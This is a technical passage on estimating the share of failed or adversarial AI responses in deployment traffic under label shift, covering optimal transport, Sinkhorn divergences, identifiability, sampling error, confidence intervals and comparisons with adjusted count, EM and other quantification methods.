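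In the two-sign example, the equivalence still holds as long as the estimate is above zero, and the noise consists of flipped signs. Fitting with ε = 0.5 amounts to assuming that 11.9% of the signs in the traffic have flipped. These flips raise the probability that a non-failure shows 0 from 0.3 to 0.348. This is almost the observed 0.35, so a small share of failures is enough to account for the difference, and the estimate falls to 0.6%.

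### Correcting the bias with the Sinkhorn divergence

The penalised cost of matching a sample to itself is usually above zero, and it varies with the sample. The *Sinkhorn divergence* subtracts these self-matching costs. If W_ε(α, β) is the penalised cost between samples α and β, the divergence is

S_ε(α, β) = W_ε(α, β) − ½W_ε(α, α) − ½W_ε(β, β).

Feydy, Séjourné and colleagues (2018) prove in *Interpolating between Optimal Transport and MMD using Sinkhorn Divergences* that, for common costs, including the squared distance on bounded data, this quantity is convex in each sample's distribution and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Under label shift, the true shares therefore minimise it at any finite ε, and they are the only minimiser if no other shares produce the same mixture. The correction also removes the difference between the two penalties, because the extra sum in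 the plain version cancels.

The extra computation is modest. The traffic's self-matching cost doesn't depend on h, so it can be left out of the search. The evaluation set's self-matching cost must be recomputed for each trial, but Feydy and colleagues report that computing the whole divergence takes roughly as much computation as the penalised cost alone.

A very large ε still discards information. With squared distances, the divergence then compares only the average positions of the two samples. Comparing averages gives the correct 10% in the two-sign example, but it fails if different shares produce the same average. The correction also can't help when the label-shift assumption is false, because the true shares may not give the closest match even without smoothing.

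### Choosing ε and the number of passes

Bigot and colleagues bound the excess transport cost, which is how much worse the estimated weights match the true distributions than the best possible weights do. The bound is the sum of three errors, up to constant factors. Finite samples add an error of order n^(−2/d) when the dimension d is greater than four, where n is the smallest number of items in any category or in the traffic. Smoothing adds an error of order ε log(1/ε), and stopping after ℓ Sinkhorn passes adds one of order 1/(εℓ). A smaller ε therefore reduces the bias but requires more passes.

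To balance these errors, they set ε = n^(−2/d) and use at least 32R⁴n^(4/d) passes, where R is the radius of a ball that contains the data. The excess cost then shrinks as n^(−2/d) log n, the same rate as for exact transport except for the logarithm. The total work grows as n^(2+4/d), which is slower than n³ when d is above four. For the Sinkhorn divergence, they obtain n^(−2/d) without the logarithm by setting ε = n^(−1/d) and using 64R⁴n^(3/d) passes. This requires stronger assumptions, including that the categories don't overlap, but embeddings of failed and sound responses probably do.

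These results don't bound the error of the shares themselves. Bigot and colleagues say they would have preferred such a bound, but the transport cost isn't curved enough in general to provide one. If the cost is nearly flat around its minimum, shares that are far from the truth can have almost the lowest cost.

The rule for ε is also a poor guide for text embeddings. With 10,000 items per category and 768 dimensions, n^(−2/d) is 0.98. An ε of that size would smooth heavily, because squared distances between embeddings of length one are at most 4. This much smoothing satisfies the rule only because the bound on the sampling error is equally large. If the texts occupy fewer dimensions, the developer would have to estimate how many before using the rule.

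Bigot and colleagues tested the choice of ε on simulated data with five Gaussian categories in six dimensions. They used 50 source items per category, 50 target items in total, and ε from 0.01 to 1. With small ε, both the penalised cost and the Sinkhorn divergence estimated the category shares about as accurately as exact transport. The rule gave ε = 0.27, somewhat above the values that worked best. They attribute the difference to a constant that the rule leaves out.

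They then limited the algorithm to five passes, although the theory suggested about 14. Small values of ε now did worse because the updates had not converged, but some intermediate values still matched exact transport. Results were similar on cell data with seven markers and ten cell types. With 50 source cells per type and 100 target cells, ten passes were enough for competitive estimates. Stopping early seemed to improve accuracy in some simulations, which their theory doesn't explain.

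### Settings to vary and report

The effect of ε depends on the scale of the costs. Multiplying all squared distances by ten has the same effect on the estimated shares as dividing ε by ten. A developer should therefore report ε as a fraction of a typical cost, such as the median C_ij, along with the form of the penalty and any rescaling of the data. CytOpT's ε of 0.0005 applies to markers scaled between 0 and 1. Freulon and colleagues warn that one outlier can change the layout of the scaled data. If it squeezes the other points together, the same ε smooths more strongly.

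The simplest check is to halve ε repeatedly, allowing more passes each time, until the shares stop changing. On a subsample small enough for exact transport, the developer can also compare the result with the exact one at ε = 0. With the plain penalty, randomly removing half of the adversarial items from the evaluation set should change the estimated shares only by sampling noise. If the adversarial share clearly falls in repeated trials, ε is probably too large.

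The report should also state the number of passes, the stopping rule, the starting weights and, for the single-loop procedure, λ. CytOpT draws deployment items at random, so its estimate varies slightly between runs, and the developer should run it with several random seeds and report the spread. To choose among settings, the developer can set aside some labelled evaluation items, mix them in known proportions that include a very rare category, and check which settings recover those proportions.

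## When categories can be told apart, and how much data that takes

Under label shift, the true category shares always give a transport cost of zero, but other shares may too, and then we can't tell which are right by collecting more data. Even when only the true shares give a cost of zero, the estimate can be too noisy to use if the categories look alike.

### When only one set of shares fits

The traffic determines the shares if the category distributions are *linearly independent*. This means that the equation

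c_1Q_1 + c_2Q_2 + … + c_KQ_K = 0

holds only when every c_k is zero. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, prove that this condition is sufficient. If two sets of shares produced the same mixture, the differences between them would solve the equation, so every difference would have to be zero. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) needs the same condition to define its estimator.

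The uniqueness result published with JCPOT (Proposition 3) uses a weaker condition, that no category is a mixture of the others. The two conditions are equivalent for two or three categories, but for four or more the weaker one is not enough to guarantee uniqueness.

Suppose that every answer in the traffic is about law or medicine and has a confident or a hedged tone. The evaluation set has two categories of failure and two of sound answers, spread over the four types of text as follows:

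| Category | Law, confident | Law, hedged | Medicine, confident | Medicine, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented legal citation | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong drug dose | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Sound, confident | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| Sound, hedged | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ |

No category here is a mixture of the others. For example, invented citations occur only in answers about law, while each of the other three categories includes answers about medicine. But an equal mix of the two failure categories contains a quarter of each type of text, and so does an equal mix of the two sound categories. Traffic with a quarter of each type therefore fits any failure rate from 0% to 100% at a transport cost of zero.

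The four distributions are arranged like the corners of a square. None is a mixture of the other three, but the centre is a mixture of either pair of opposite corners, so more than one set of weights produces it. Three categories form a triangle, where each point has only one set of weights.

If the transport cost between two mixtures is zero, the mixtures are equal. Their weights are guaranteed to be equal too only if the category distributions are linearly independent. Bigot and colleagues assume that the weights are unique and relate this assumption to affine independence. For probability distributions, affine independence is the same as linear independence because each distribution sums to one. Categories that have no texts in common are always linearly independent.

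Even when the categories are linearly dependent, some traffic fits only one set of shares. In the example, the only way to change the shares without changing the mixture is to add the same amount to both failure categories and subtract it from both sound ones, or the reverse. If the traffic contains no wrong doses and no confident sound answers, either change would make a share negative, so only the true shares fit. If the four categories were kinds of prompt instead of outcomes, such a change would affect the estimated failure rate only if the first two categories' failure rates added up to a different total than the last two's.

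Real embeddings have many dimensions, so exact dependence is unlikely, but the categories can come close to it. Suppose that 60% of the invented citations, instead of half, appear in confident answers. The four distributions are now linearly independent, and the share of invented citations is

5 × (f_1 − f_2 − f_3 + f_4),

where f_1 to f_4 are the fractions of the traffic in the table's four columns. With 1,000 traffic texts spread about evenly over the columns, the expression in brackets has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. The estimated share then has a standard error of 16 points, even if the developer knows the category distributions exactly.

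### What the embedding keeps

The estimator compares embeddings of the texts. Garg and colleagues show that label shift still holds after any mapping of the data, as long as the developer applies the same mapping to both samples.

Ziegler and Czyż (2024) point out in *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators* that categories can be linearly independent in the raw data but not after a feature extractor or classifier has reduced the data. In the extreme case, an embedding gives every text the same coordinates, and the embedded traffic contains no information about the categories' shares. An embedding can't make categories linearly independent if they are linearly dependent as raw text.

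Discarding detail also has advantages. Garg and colleagues note that matching high-dimensional data directly is hard with finite samples, and that a well-chosen mapping makes it easier. Ziegler and Czyż add that the category distributions may be stable after the mapping even if they aren't in the raw data. A developer can map the data to embeddings of prompts, embeddings of whole transcripts, or classifier scores.

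**Prompt embeddings** suit the input design. Coding requests and factual questions use different words, so a general text embedding should separate them well. Adversarial prompts are probably harder to separate, because their writers often disguise them as ordinary requests.

Prompt embeddings are less suited to estimating outcomes, because the same prompt can lead to both a failure and a sound response. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, collected 150 responses to each of 5,694 safety prompts from two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B. Qwen gave at least one unsafe response to 1,554 of the prompts, and 7.54% of all its responses were unsafe. About 28% of its responses to those 1,554 prompts were therefore unsafe, and the other 72% had the same prompt embeddings as the unsafe ones. For Gemma, the equivalent unsafe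 share was about 12%.

Broadwater and Broadwater also tested whether a prompt's text helps predict failure. They took the prompts that had produced no failures in a separate run of five responses and ranked them with a classifier that used an embedding of the prompt and 35 simple text features. Qwen failed at least once in the 150 responses on 40.8% of the prompts in the riskiest tenth, compared with 16.0% of all the ranked prompts. For Gemma, the figures were 7.1% and 3.8%.

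These results can be turned into a two-sign example, where the sign is whether a prompt is in the riskiest tenth. For Qwen, 25.4% of the prompts that later failed were in that tenth, compared with 7.1% of those that didn't, a gap of 0.18. For Gemma, the figures are 18.7% and 9.7%, a gap of 0.09. The gap in the original two-sign example is 0.5. The gap over all prompts may be larger than the ones measured here, because the test left out prompts that had already failed and a single cut-off discards part of the ranking.

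Distances between embeddings carried much of the information, which is encouraging for optimal transport. When Qwen's prompts were ranked only by their similarity to the five most similar prompts with early failures, the top tenth failed 2.40 times as often as average, compared with 2.54 times when the classifier ranked them. The useful features differed between models. With text features alone, the top tenth failed 2.48 times as often as average for Qwen but only 1.12 times for Gemma, where embeddings alone gave 1.73. A developer should therefore test the embedding again for each new model. All these results come from one benchmark, and Broadwater and Broadwater say this doesn't establish that they would transfer to production traffic.

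**Transcript embeddings** are computed from the response as well as the prompt, so they can in principle separate a failure from a sound answer to the same prompt. This is easier when the failure changes much of the response, as broken code or a refusal does. Replacing a real citation with an invented one may barely change the embedding, which mostly reflects topic and style. Sampling noise in topic and style also adds to the transport cost and can hide such a small change.

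*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) offers indirect evidence that a text's meaning predicts failure poorly. Saban took 1,253 tasks from six benchmarks, each of which at least one leading model had failed, and grouped them by their text embeddings and by which of 18 models failed them. With text embeddings alone, 45.2% of the tasks didn't fit into any group, and only 40% of the groups contained tasks from more than one benchmark. With a weight of 0.9 on the pass and fail records and 0.1 on the embeddings, these figures were 3.0% and 86.7%. But Saban had to fill in 55.2% of the entries in the pass and fail records with averages, and a standard measure of how well groups separate was higher at another weighting. To use such records on traffic, a developer would also have to run many models on every prompt and grade the answers.

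**Classifier scores** capture the differences between texts that help predict their category. The developer uses the labels to train a classifier to predict the category, then applies optimal transport to its scores, a list of K probabilities for each text. Whether the scores can determine the categories' shares depends on the confusion matrix, which contains the average scores for the texts in each category. A classifier is calibrated if, among texts with the same scores, the fraction in each category equals the score for that category. Garg and colleagues prove that, for a calibrated classifier, the categories' score distributions are linearly independent exactly when the confusion matrix is invertible.

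With two categories, the matrix is invertible whenever the average failure score differs between failures and non-failures. A biased judge can therefore still be useful. In the example with law and medicine, if the evaluation set has equal numbers in all four categories, the best possible classifier gives every text a score of ½ for one failure category and ½ for one sound category. The rows of its confusion matrix are

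invented citation: ½, 0, ¼, ¼

wrong dose: 0, ½, ¼, ¼

sound, confident: ¼, ¼, ½, 0

sound, hedged: ¼, ¼, 0, ½.

The first two rows have the same sum as the last two, so the matrix isn't invertible.

A judge that checks whether a cited case exists uses information that an embedding of the transcript doesn't contain. But some judges flag both categories at almost the same rate. In one family of attacks on AI agents, Saban found that a judge's estimate of the success rate differed from the real execution rate by 73 to 100 percentage points. If a judge flags successful and unsuccessful attacks about equally often, its scores can't determine the share of either.

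The classifier must be trained on data separate from the evaluation set. A classifier usually separates the items it was trained on more cleanly than new ones, so evaluating on those items would violate the label shift assumption for the scores. Ziegler and Czyż show that a classifier with fewer possible labels than there are categories can't determine every category's share, although it may determine some.

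### Sampling error

In the two-sign example, failures show 0 with probability q_F = 0.8 and non-failures with probability q_N = 0.3. If a fraction p of the traffic shows 0, the failure share is

h = (p − q_N)/(q_F − q_N).

The developer has to estimate p from m traffic texts, q_N from n_N labelled non-failures and q_F from n_F labelled failures. When the errors are small, the variance of the estimated share is about

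[p(1 − p)/m + (1 − h)² q_N(1 − q_N)/n_N + h² q_F(1 − q_F)/n_F] / (q_F − q_N)².

If the true share is 10% and we have 1,000 traffic texts, p has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Dividing by the gap of 0.5 doubles this to 3.0 points in the estimated share. With 500 labelled non-failures, q_N has a standard error of 2.0 points, which contributes 3.7 points to the error in the share. More traffic can't reduce this contribution. Sampling error from a separate set of 500 labelled failures contributes only 0.4 points. Together, the three sources give the estimated share a standard error of 4.8 points, so estimates from about 1% to 19% would be unsurprising.

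The table shows how the standard error depends on the three sample sizes. In the last column, failures show 0 with probability 0.35 instead of 0.8, which cuts the gap to 0.05.

| Traffic texts | Labelled non-failures | Labelled failures | Standard error, gap 0.5 | Standard error, gap 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 4.8 points | 47 points |
| 10,000 | 500 | 500 | 3.8 points | 38 points |
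| Unlimited | 500 | 500 | 3.7 points | 37 points |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 1.5 points | 15 points |

Dividing the gap by ten multiplies the error by about ten, and getting back to the original error takes about a hundred times as much data. The figures in the last column are rough, because with 500 labelled items in each category the estimated gap has a standard error of 0.03. In the first row of that column, the true share is 10%, but the estimator would return exactly 0% in about four samples out of ten because it doesn't allow negative shares.

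With more than two categories, the condition number of the table of category distributions plays a similar role to the gap. It is an upper bound on the ratio of the relative error in the shares to the relative error in the observed frequencies. For the two-sign table, the condition number is 2.0 when the gap is 0.5 and 22 when the gap is 0.05. Ziegler and Czyż warn that solving for the shares is numerically unstable when the condition number is large.

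When failures are rare, most of the labelling effort should go to non-failures. An error in the distribution of non-failures is weighted by their share of traffic, 1 − h, while an error in the distribution of failures is weighted by only h. An evaluation set that consists mainly of failures is therefore badly suited to estimating a low failure rate.

The more the categories overlap, the less information an unlabelled text carries about their shares. Chow proves that unlabelled data carry as much information about the shares as labelled data only if no two categories overlap. In the two-sign example, a developer who labelled 1,000 traffic texts correctly would get a standard error of 0.95 points. Without the labels, the standard error is 3.0 points even if the developer knows both category distributions exactly, so it takes about ten unlabelled texts to provide as much information as one labelled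 text.

Estimating a low failure rate this way takes very large samples. Suppose the true rate is 1% and the developer wants a standard error of 0.25 percentage points. With a gap of 0.5, this takes about 270,000 traffic texts and as many labelled non-failures. A classifier that flags 98% of failures and 3% of non-failures, like the one in the rooftop example, reduces this to about 12,000 of each. Labelling about 1,600 random traffic texts would be just as precise, but the developer can reuse the evaluation set's labels for later traffic samples for as long as label shift holds.

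The gaps calculated from Broadwater and Broadwater's results also imply large errors. With 1,000 unlabelled prompts and exact knowledge of how often each category shows the sign, the standard error would be about 5 percentage points for Qwen, where the true share was 16.0%, and about 10.5 for Gemma, where it was 3.8%.

### Bootstrap and Bayesian intervals

There is no comparably simple formula for a real embedding with many dimensions, but a developer can estimate the sampling error with the bootstrap. Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025), in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*, used a version that resamples both datasets. Applied to optimal transport, it has three steps:

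1. Draw items with replacement from each category of the evaluation set, keeping the number in each category the same.
2. Draw m items with replacement from the traffic.
3. Estimate the shares again from the two new samples.

After 1,000 repetitions, the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the estimates is a 95% interval. Igiraneza and colleagues tested this procedure on other estimators, so its accuracy for optimal transport is uncertain. One reason for doubt is that each resample repeats some items and leaves out about 37% of the originals. In high dimensions, this increases the distance to the nearest match, and the transport cost depends on these distances.

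Resampling should include the labelled items as well as the traffic. Theoretical work often leaves out the error from the labelled items. *Comments on Friedman's Method for Class Distribution Estimation* (2024), for instance, generally treats the category distributions as known. In the two-sign example with 1,000 traffic texts and 500 labelled items of each kind, treating them as known would give a standard error of 3.0 points instead of 4.8.

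Igiraneza and colleagues' experiments may show the same problem. For one estimator that relies on calibrated probabilities, the bootstrap intervals contained the true share less often than they should have, and this got worse as the traffic sample grew. They had fitted the calibration only once, outside the bootstrap. That may explain the result, because the intervals then left out calibration error, which doesn't shrink with more traffic.

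The bootstrap also assumes the items are independent. A user may send fifty similar messages in a day, and these contain less information than fifty from different people. The developer can allow for this by resampling users instead of messages. Broadwater and Broadwater acknowledge a similar limitation in their own intervals, which they compute by resampling prompts one by one even though the prompts come in groups with related intents. Intervals for very small shares need particular caution, since many resamples may give an estimate of exactly 0%.

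A Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution over the possible shares and updates it with the data. Ziegler and Czyż first assign every text to one of a fixed number of cells, which can be a classifier's labels or clusters of embeddings. If a text from category k falls into cell c with probability φ_kc, a traffic text falls into that cell with probability

π_1φ_1c + π_2φ_2c + … + π_Kφ_Kc.

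The method estimates the shares π_k and the probabilities φ_kc together, so the interval includes the uncertainty from both samples. It never produces a negative share. Since it doesn't use transport costs, a developer would run it as a check on the transport estimator.

A Bayesian interval also shows when the data can't determine the shares. In the example with law and medicine, suppose the traffic has a quarter of each type of text. With a uniform prior and unlimited data, every failure rate from 0% to 100% would remain equally likely. An optimiser that starts from equal shares and minimises transport cost would reach zero immediately and report 50%, without indicating that the data can't determine the failure rate.

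Igiraneza and colleagues developed a related method for two categories, *Precise Quantifier*, which sorts classifier scores into four bins. They compared its intervals with bootstrap intervals on simulated data and on book and film reviews, varying the true share of one category from 0% to 100%. Its intervals were shorter than the reliable bootstrap intervals and contained the true share at least as often as intended.

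In their simulations, the interval's width depended on the classifier's quality and the amount of data. They measured quality by the probability that the classifier scores a random positive item above a random negative one. With 1,000 labelled and 100 unlabelled items, the average width of a 50% interval was about 13 percentage points when this probability was 0.76, and about 5 points when it was 0.96. With the weaker classifier, reducing the labelled set to 100 items increased the width to about 17 points. With 1,000 labelled items, increasing the unlabelled sample from 100 to 500 reduced the width from 13 to 7 points, and with larger samples it levelled off at about 5. If the errors are roughly normal, a 95% interval would be almost three times as wide, so those 5 points would become about 15.

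Both kinds of interval measure sampling error under the assumption of label shift. They don't include the bias from ε or from drift within a category, and they narrow with more data even if the estimate is wrong.

Wrong labels are another source of error that these intervals leave out. Broadwater and Broadwater compared their automated judge with a human on 200 responses, about half of which were failures according to the human. The two agreed on 80% of them. Taking the human's labels as correct, 18.9% of the responses that the judge called failures were not, and 20.9% of those it called non-failures were failures. If the labels in the two-sign evaluation set had the same error rates, the texts labelled as non-failures would show 0 with probability

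0.209 × 0.8 + 0.791 × 0.3 = 0.40.

In the traffic, 35% of texts show 0. This share is lower than among the supposed non-failures, so the estimator would return a failure rate of 0% instead of 10%. With 1,000 traffic texts and 500 labelled items of each kind, nearly every bootstrap resample would typically also return 0%.

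## Other estimators of category shares and their measured accuracy

Transport is one of several ways to estimate category shares under label shift. Some alternatives train a classifier on labelled items and correct its output on the traffic. Others compare the labelled items with the traffic directly, as transport does, but use a distance that takes less computation. Researchers have tested these alternatives much more widely than transport.

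### Counting and adjusted count

In the two-sign example, where 10% of the traffic fails, counting predicted labels gives an estimate of 35%. Averaging the classifier's predicted probabilities instead gives 40%, the same wrong answer as nearest-neighbour matching, because the probabilities are correct only for a sample with the same failure rate as the evaluation set.

*Adjusted count* corrects the count with error rates measured on labelled items:

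1. Train a classifier on some of the labelled items.
2. On the remaining ones, measure the fraction of failures it flags, q_F, and the fraction of non-failures it flags, q_N.
3. Run it on the traffic and record the fraction it flags, p.
4. Solve p = h × q_F + (1 − h) × q_N for the failure share h.

The solution is h = (p − q_N)/(q_F − q_N). In the two-sign example, the classifier flags every text showing 0, so adjusted count gives 10%, the same as transport. The transport cost is zero exactly where the equation in step 4 holds.

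Adjusted count also corrects the estimate for the rare adversarial prompts. The classifier with a 98% detection rate and a 3% false-positive rate flags 3.475% of the traffic, and (3.475 − 3)/(98 − 3) = 0.5%, the true share. However, this requires a very precise estimate of the false-positive rate. If the developer measures it on 500 ordinary prompts, the standard error is 0.76 percentage points. A measured value of 2.5% would double the estimated share to 1.0%, and a value of 3.5% would make it negative, which the developer would have to report as 0%.

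With more than two categories, the error rates form a confusion matrix. Lipton and colleagues call their version Black Box Shift Estimation (BBSE), because it needs only the classifier's outputs. Let C_ik be the fraction of evaluation items that belong to category k and receive label i, and let w_k = π_k/α_k be the factor by which the share of category k changes between the evaluation set and the traffic. The fraction of the traffic that receives label i is then

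C_i1w_1 + C_i2w_2 + … + C_iKw_K.

This gives one equation per label. In the two-sign example they are

0.35 = 0.40w_F + 0.15w_N

0.65 = 0.10w_F + 0.35w_N,

with the solution w_F = 0.2 and w_N = 1.8. Failures make up half of the evaluation set, so their share of the traffic is 0.2 × 50% = 10%. The "hard" version of BBSE uses predicted labels, as here, and the "soft" version uses predicted probabilities.

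*Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) warns that solving these equations can amplify small errors in the confusion matrix. Chow adds that BBSE does badly when a category that is rare in the evaluation set becomes common in the traffic. The estimate then relies heavily on that category's error rates, which the developer has measured on only a few items.

### Maximum likelihood

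The maximum-likelihood estimate is the set of shares under which the observed traffic would have been most probable. The usual way to find it is the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which starts from the evaluation set's shares and repeats two steps:

1. For each traffic text, multiply the classifier's probability for category k by h_k/α_k, the current estimate of the share divided by the share in the evaluation set. Rescale the results so that they add up to one.
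2. Average these corrected probabilities over the traffic. The averages are the new shares h_k.

In the two-sign example, step 1 changes nothing on the first pass, so the pass returns 40%, the same as averaging probabilities. The next pass starts from a failure share of 40% instead of 50%, so it lowers every text's failure probability and returns 32.7%. The estimate is 14.9% after ten passes and 11.4% after twenty, and converges to 10%. Stopping early therefore leaves the estimate too close to the evaluation set's shares.

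EM requires the classifier's probabilities to be calibrated. Suppose the classifier is overconfident and reports failure probabilities of 90% and 10% for the two signs, instead of the evaluation set's 73% and 22%. EM then converges to 31%. Adjusted count still gives 10%, whether it uses the classifier's labels or its probabilities, because it measures the classifier's behaviour on labelled items. A developer who uses a judge's stated confidence in EM should first calibrate that confidence on labelled items.

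Maximum likelihood makes better use of the data than BBSE when the classifier is calibrated. Garg and colleagues show that BBSE is roughly equivalent to maximum likelihood with a coarse form of calibration, and they attribute its larger errors to the information that this calibration discards. For example, BBSE counts one flag for a text whether its chance of being a failure is 51% or 99%. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which EM with a bias-correcting calibration step consistently beat BBSE.

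### Energy distance and kernel matching

Energy distance needs no classifier. It uses the average distances between texts, which the developer has to compute only once. Let b_k be the average distance from an item in category k to a traffic text, and A_kl the average distance between an item in category k and one in category l. The estimated shares minimise

2 × (h_1b_1 + … + h_Kb_K) − sum of h_kh_lA_kl over all k and l.

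The energy distance also has a term for the distances within the traffic, but this term is the same for every h. For three categories, the developer needs only three values of b_k and a three-by-three table of A_kl, however many texts there are. Transport requires solving for a new plan each time the weights change. In the two-sign example, the full energy distance is ½ × (h − 0.1)², a parabola with its minimum at h = 10%, whereas the transport distance is V-shaped.

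Kernel matching uses a measure of similarity instead of distance, often one that falls off with distance along a bell curve. The developer must choose how fast it falls. If it falls too fast, almost no two texts count as similar. A similarity that falls too slowly reduces the method to comparing little more than the samples' average positions. A common choice, the "median trick", sets the scale to the median distance between items. Lipton and colleagues used it for the kernel method they compared with BBSE.

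The Sinkhorn divergence lies between transport and these methods. When the cost is the plain distance, the divergence approaches transport for small ε and half the energy distance for very large ε.

### When the estimators disagree

Adjusted count, calibrated EM, energy distance and transport all give the true shares when data is unlimited, the shift is a label shift, and the categories can be told apart. In a finite sample, usually no set of weights reproduces the traffic exactly, so each method approximates it differently.

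Suppose the true failure rate is 10% and a judge gives every response a suspicion score from 0 to 3. The developer can flag responses that score at least 1, at least 2, or 3, and each cut-off gives its own adjusted count. The fractions flagged in the traffic sample differ slightly from their expected values of 54%, 16% and 5.8%.

| Cut-off | Failures flagged | Non-failures flagged | Traffic sample flagged | Adjusted count |
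|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 90% | 50% | 56% | 15.0% |
| At least 2 | 70% | 10% | 17% | 11.7% |
| 3 | 40% | 2% | 5.5% | 9.2% |

If the cost is the plain distance between scores, the transport cost is

0.40 × |h − 15.0%| + 0.60 × |h − 11.7%| + 0.38 × |h − 9.2%|.

The multipliers are the gaps between the two flagging rates at each cut-off. The cost is lowest at 11.7%, the median of the three adjusted counts weighted by these gaps. Energy distance instead uses the mean of the same counts weighted by the squared gaps, which is 11.9%. EM gives 10.6%. The estimates differ little, except for an adjusted count at a badly chosen cut-off.

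George Forman proposed several ways to choose the cut-off. His "median sweep" takes the unweighted median of the adjusted counts at all cut-offs where the gap is large enough. Friedman's method flags a text if its predicted failure probability exceeds the failures' share of the evaluation set. *Comments on Friedman's Method for Class Distribution Estimation* shows that this rule gives the largest possible gap. Median sweep and Friedman's method both return 11.7% here.

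The estimators all assume label shift, so when that assumption fails they can all return the same wrong share. Agreement between them therefore doesn't show that label shift holds.

### Accuracy on blood samples and simulated data

The largest CytOpT test used blood samples that seven laboratories had stained and measured. Experts had sorted the cells of every sample into ten types by hand, based on seven markers. Freulon and colleagues used the labels of one sample from a Stanford laboratory to estimate the ten shares in 61 others. More than 90% of the estimates were within 5 percentage points of the experts' figures, and more than 99% were within 10. In an easier test with two cell types, CytOpT estimated one type's share at 73.3%, compared with an actual share of 73.9%.

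With ten cell types, the average share is 10%, so a 5-point error is half the average share. For a failure that occurs once in a thousand conversations, an estimate with that much error would be useless, because the true share is 0.1% and the estimate could be 5.1%. Even the 0.6-point error from the easier test is six times the true share. The 90% figure is also weak evidence of accuracy on rare cell types, because a method that always reported 0% for a type with a true share of 3% would count as accurate to within 5 points.

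Freulon and colleagues compared CytOpT with three methods designed for cell data. Two of them, flowMeans and Cytometree, were clearly less accurate. The third, OptimalFlow, was nearly as accurate as CytOpT on most samples, though it tended to underestimate rare cell types and overestimate common ones. It learned from nine labelled samples, while CytOpT used one. CytOpT did much better on samples from Miami, whose measurements were shifted relative to Stanford's. All three other methods assign cells to groups and then count them, so the comparison shows an advantage over counting but doesn't test CytOpT against adjusted count or EM.

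Redko and colleagues report JCPOT's errors in the estimated shares only on simulated data with two categories. The target had 400 items, split 20% to 80%, and the method learned from 2 to 20 labelled sets of 500 items each. The errors of the two shares added up to 0.027 to 0.045, so each share was off by about 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points. More labelled sets did not steadily reduce the error. A competing method by Scott and colleagues had summed errors of 0.01 to 0.22. It was more accurate than JCPOT with two labelled sets but much less accurate with 14 or 20.

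On satellite images of Zurich, Redko and colleagues measured how many image segments each method classified correctly. With 17 labelled images, JCPOT classified 73% correctly, compared with 59% for a variant of EM and 63% for a kernel method. The EM variant and the kernel method were not designed for several labelled sets, so Redko and colleagues pooled all the images into one set for them. These figures don't show how accurate the estimated shares were, because errors in individual labels can cancel out in the category totals.

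### The 2025 comparison of 24 methods

Schumacher, Strohmaier and Lemmerich (2025), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods*, tested 24 methods in more than five million runs. They used 40 public tabular datasets on subjects such as credit applications, wine quality and spam. For each dataset with two categories, they combined six category shares in the training data with twelve in the test data, including 0% and 1%, and varied the amount of training data. In the main experiments, every method that needed a separate classifier used a simple one, logistic regression.

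The table gives the average error of some of the methods, summed over all categories. With two categories, the error in each share is half of that sum.

| Method | Two categories | Three to five categories |
|---|---|---|
| Counting predicted labels | 0.529 | 0.696 |
| Averaging predicted probabilities | 0.481 | 0.564 |
| Adjusted count, original formula | 0.324 | 0.708 |
| Adjusted count, confusion matrix with labels | 0.224 | 0.389 |
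| Adjusted count, confusion matrix with probabilities | 0.107 | 0.289 |
| Median sweep | 0.088 | 0.437 |
| Forman's mixture model | 0.090 | 0.466 |
| EM | 0.134 | 0.284 |
| Energy distance | 0.139 | 0.288 |
| HDx | 0.127 | 0.240 |

In the two-category tests, counting was off by 26 percentage points per share, while the best methods were off by about 4.5. Friedman's method and HDy, which sorts classifier scores into bins and compares the resulting histograms, were also among the best for two categories. No method was best in every test.

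Forman's mixture model, one of the most accurate estimators, is a transport method. Moreo, González and del Coz (2024), in *Kernel Density Estimation for Multiclass Quantification*, explain that it is equivalent to minimising the transport distance between classifier scores. It is therefore the weighted median from the example with suspicion scores, which may be why its error is so close to the median sweep's. Its low error is good evidence for transport on the scores of a two-category classifier, but little evidence about transport between embeddings, where the distances depend on hundreds of dimensions and no classifier has picked out the relevant ones.

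Errors were much larger with three to five categories, and the methods ranked differently. The median sweep and Forman's mixture model handle only two categories at a time, so Schumacher and colleagues had to apply them to each category against the rest. This violates the label shift assumption. In the example with three kinds of prompt, "everything except coding" is 62.5% adversarial in the evaluation set but less than 1% adversarial in the traffic, so the distribution of prompts in this combined category changes even though the distributions of factual and adversarial prompts don't. Methods that estimate all the shares together, as CytOpT and JCPOT do, avoid this problem. HDx, which compares histograms of the original features one feature at a time, was the best of these methods.

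Schumacher and colleagues also ran the methods on Amazon product reviews from the LeQua 2022 competition, which represents each review by the average of its word embeddings. With 28 product categories, EM and the probability version of adjusted count did best. HDx did relatively poorly, possibly because good bins for the embeddings were hard to find. When they tuned every method on samples with known shares, EM came first on both this task and a two-category sentiment task. Tuning classifiers to label single items more accurately had no consistent benefit on the reviews, so the error in the estimated shares is a better basis for choosing settings than the classifier's accuracy.

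### Kernel density methods

Moreo, González and del Coz developed a method that estimates the whole distribution of classifier scores in each category. It places a bell curve around the scores of every labelled item and sums the curves, then finds the category shares that make the traffic's scores most probable. Earlier methods for several categories used a separate histogram for each category's score, which loses information about how the scores vary together.

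*Geometry-Aware Bayesian Quantification via Compositional Data Analysis* (Moreo, González and del Coz, 2026) improves the method for scores near 0 or 1, where the bell curves extend to impossible values. It measures distances by the ratios between scores. These ratios become unstable when scores are near zero, so it also moves all scores towards the middle, by an amount chosen for each dataset that ranged from 0.1% to 99.9% of the way. Without this adjustment, the method failed badly on five datasets.

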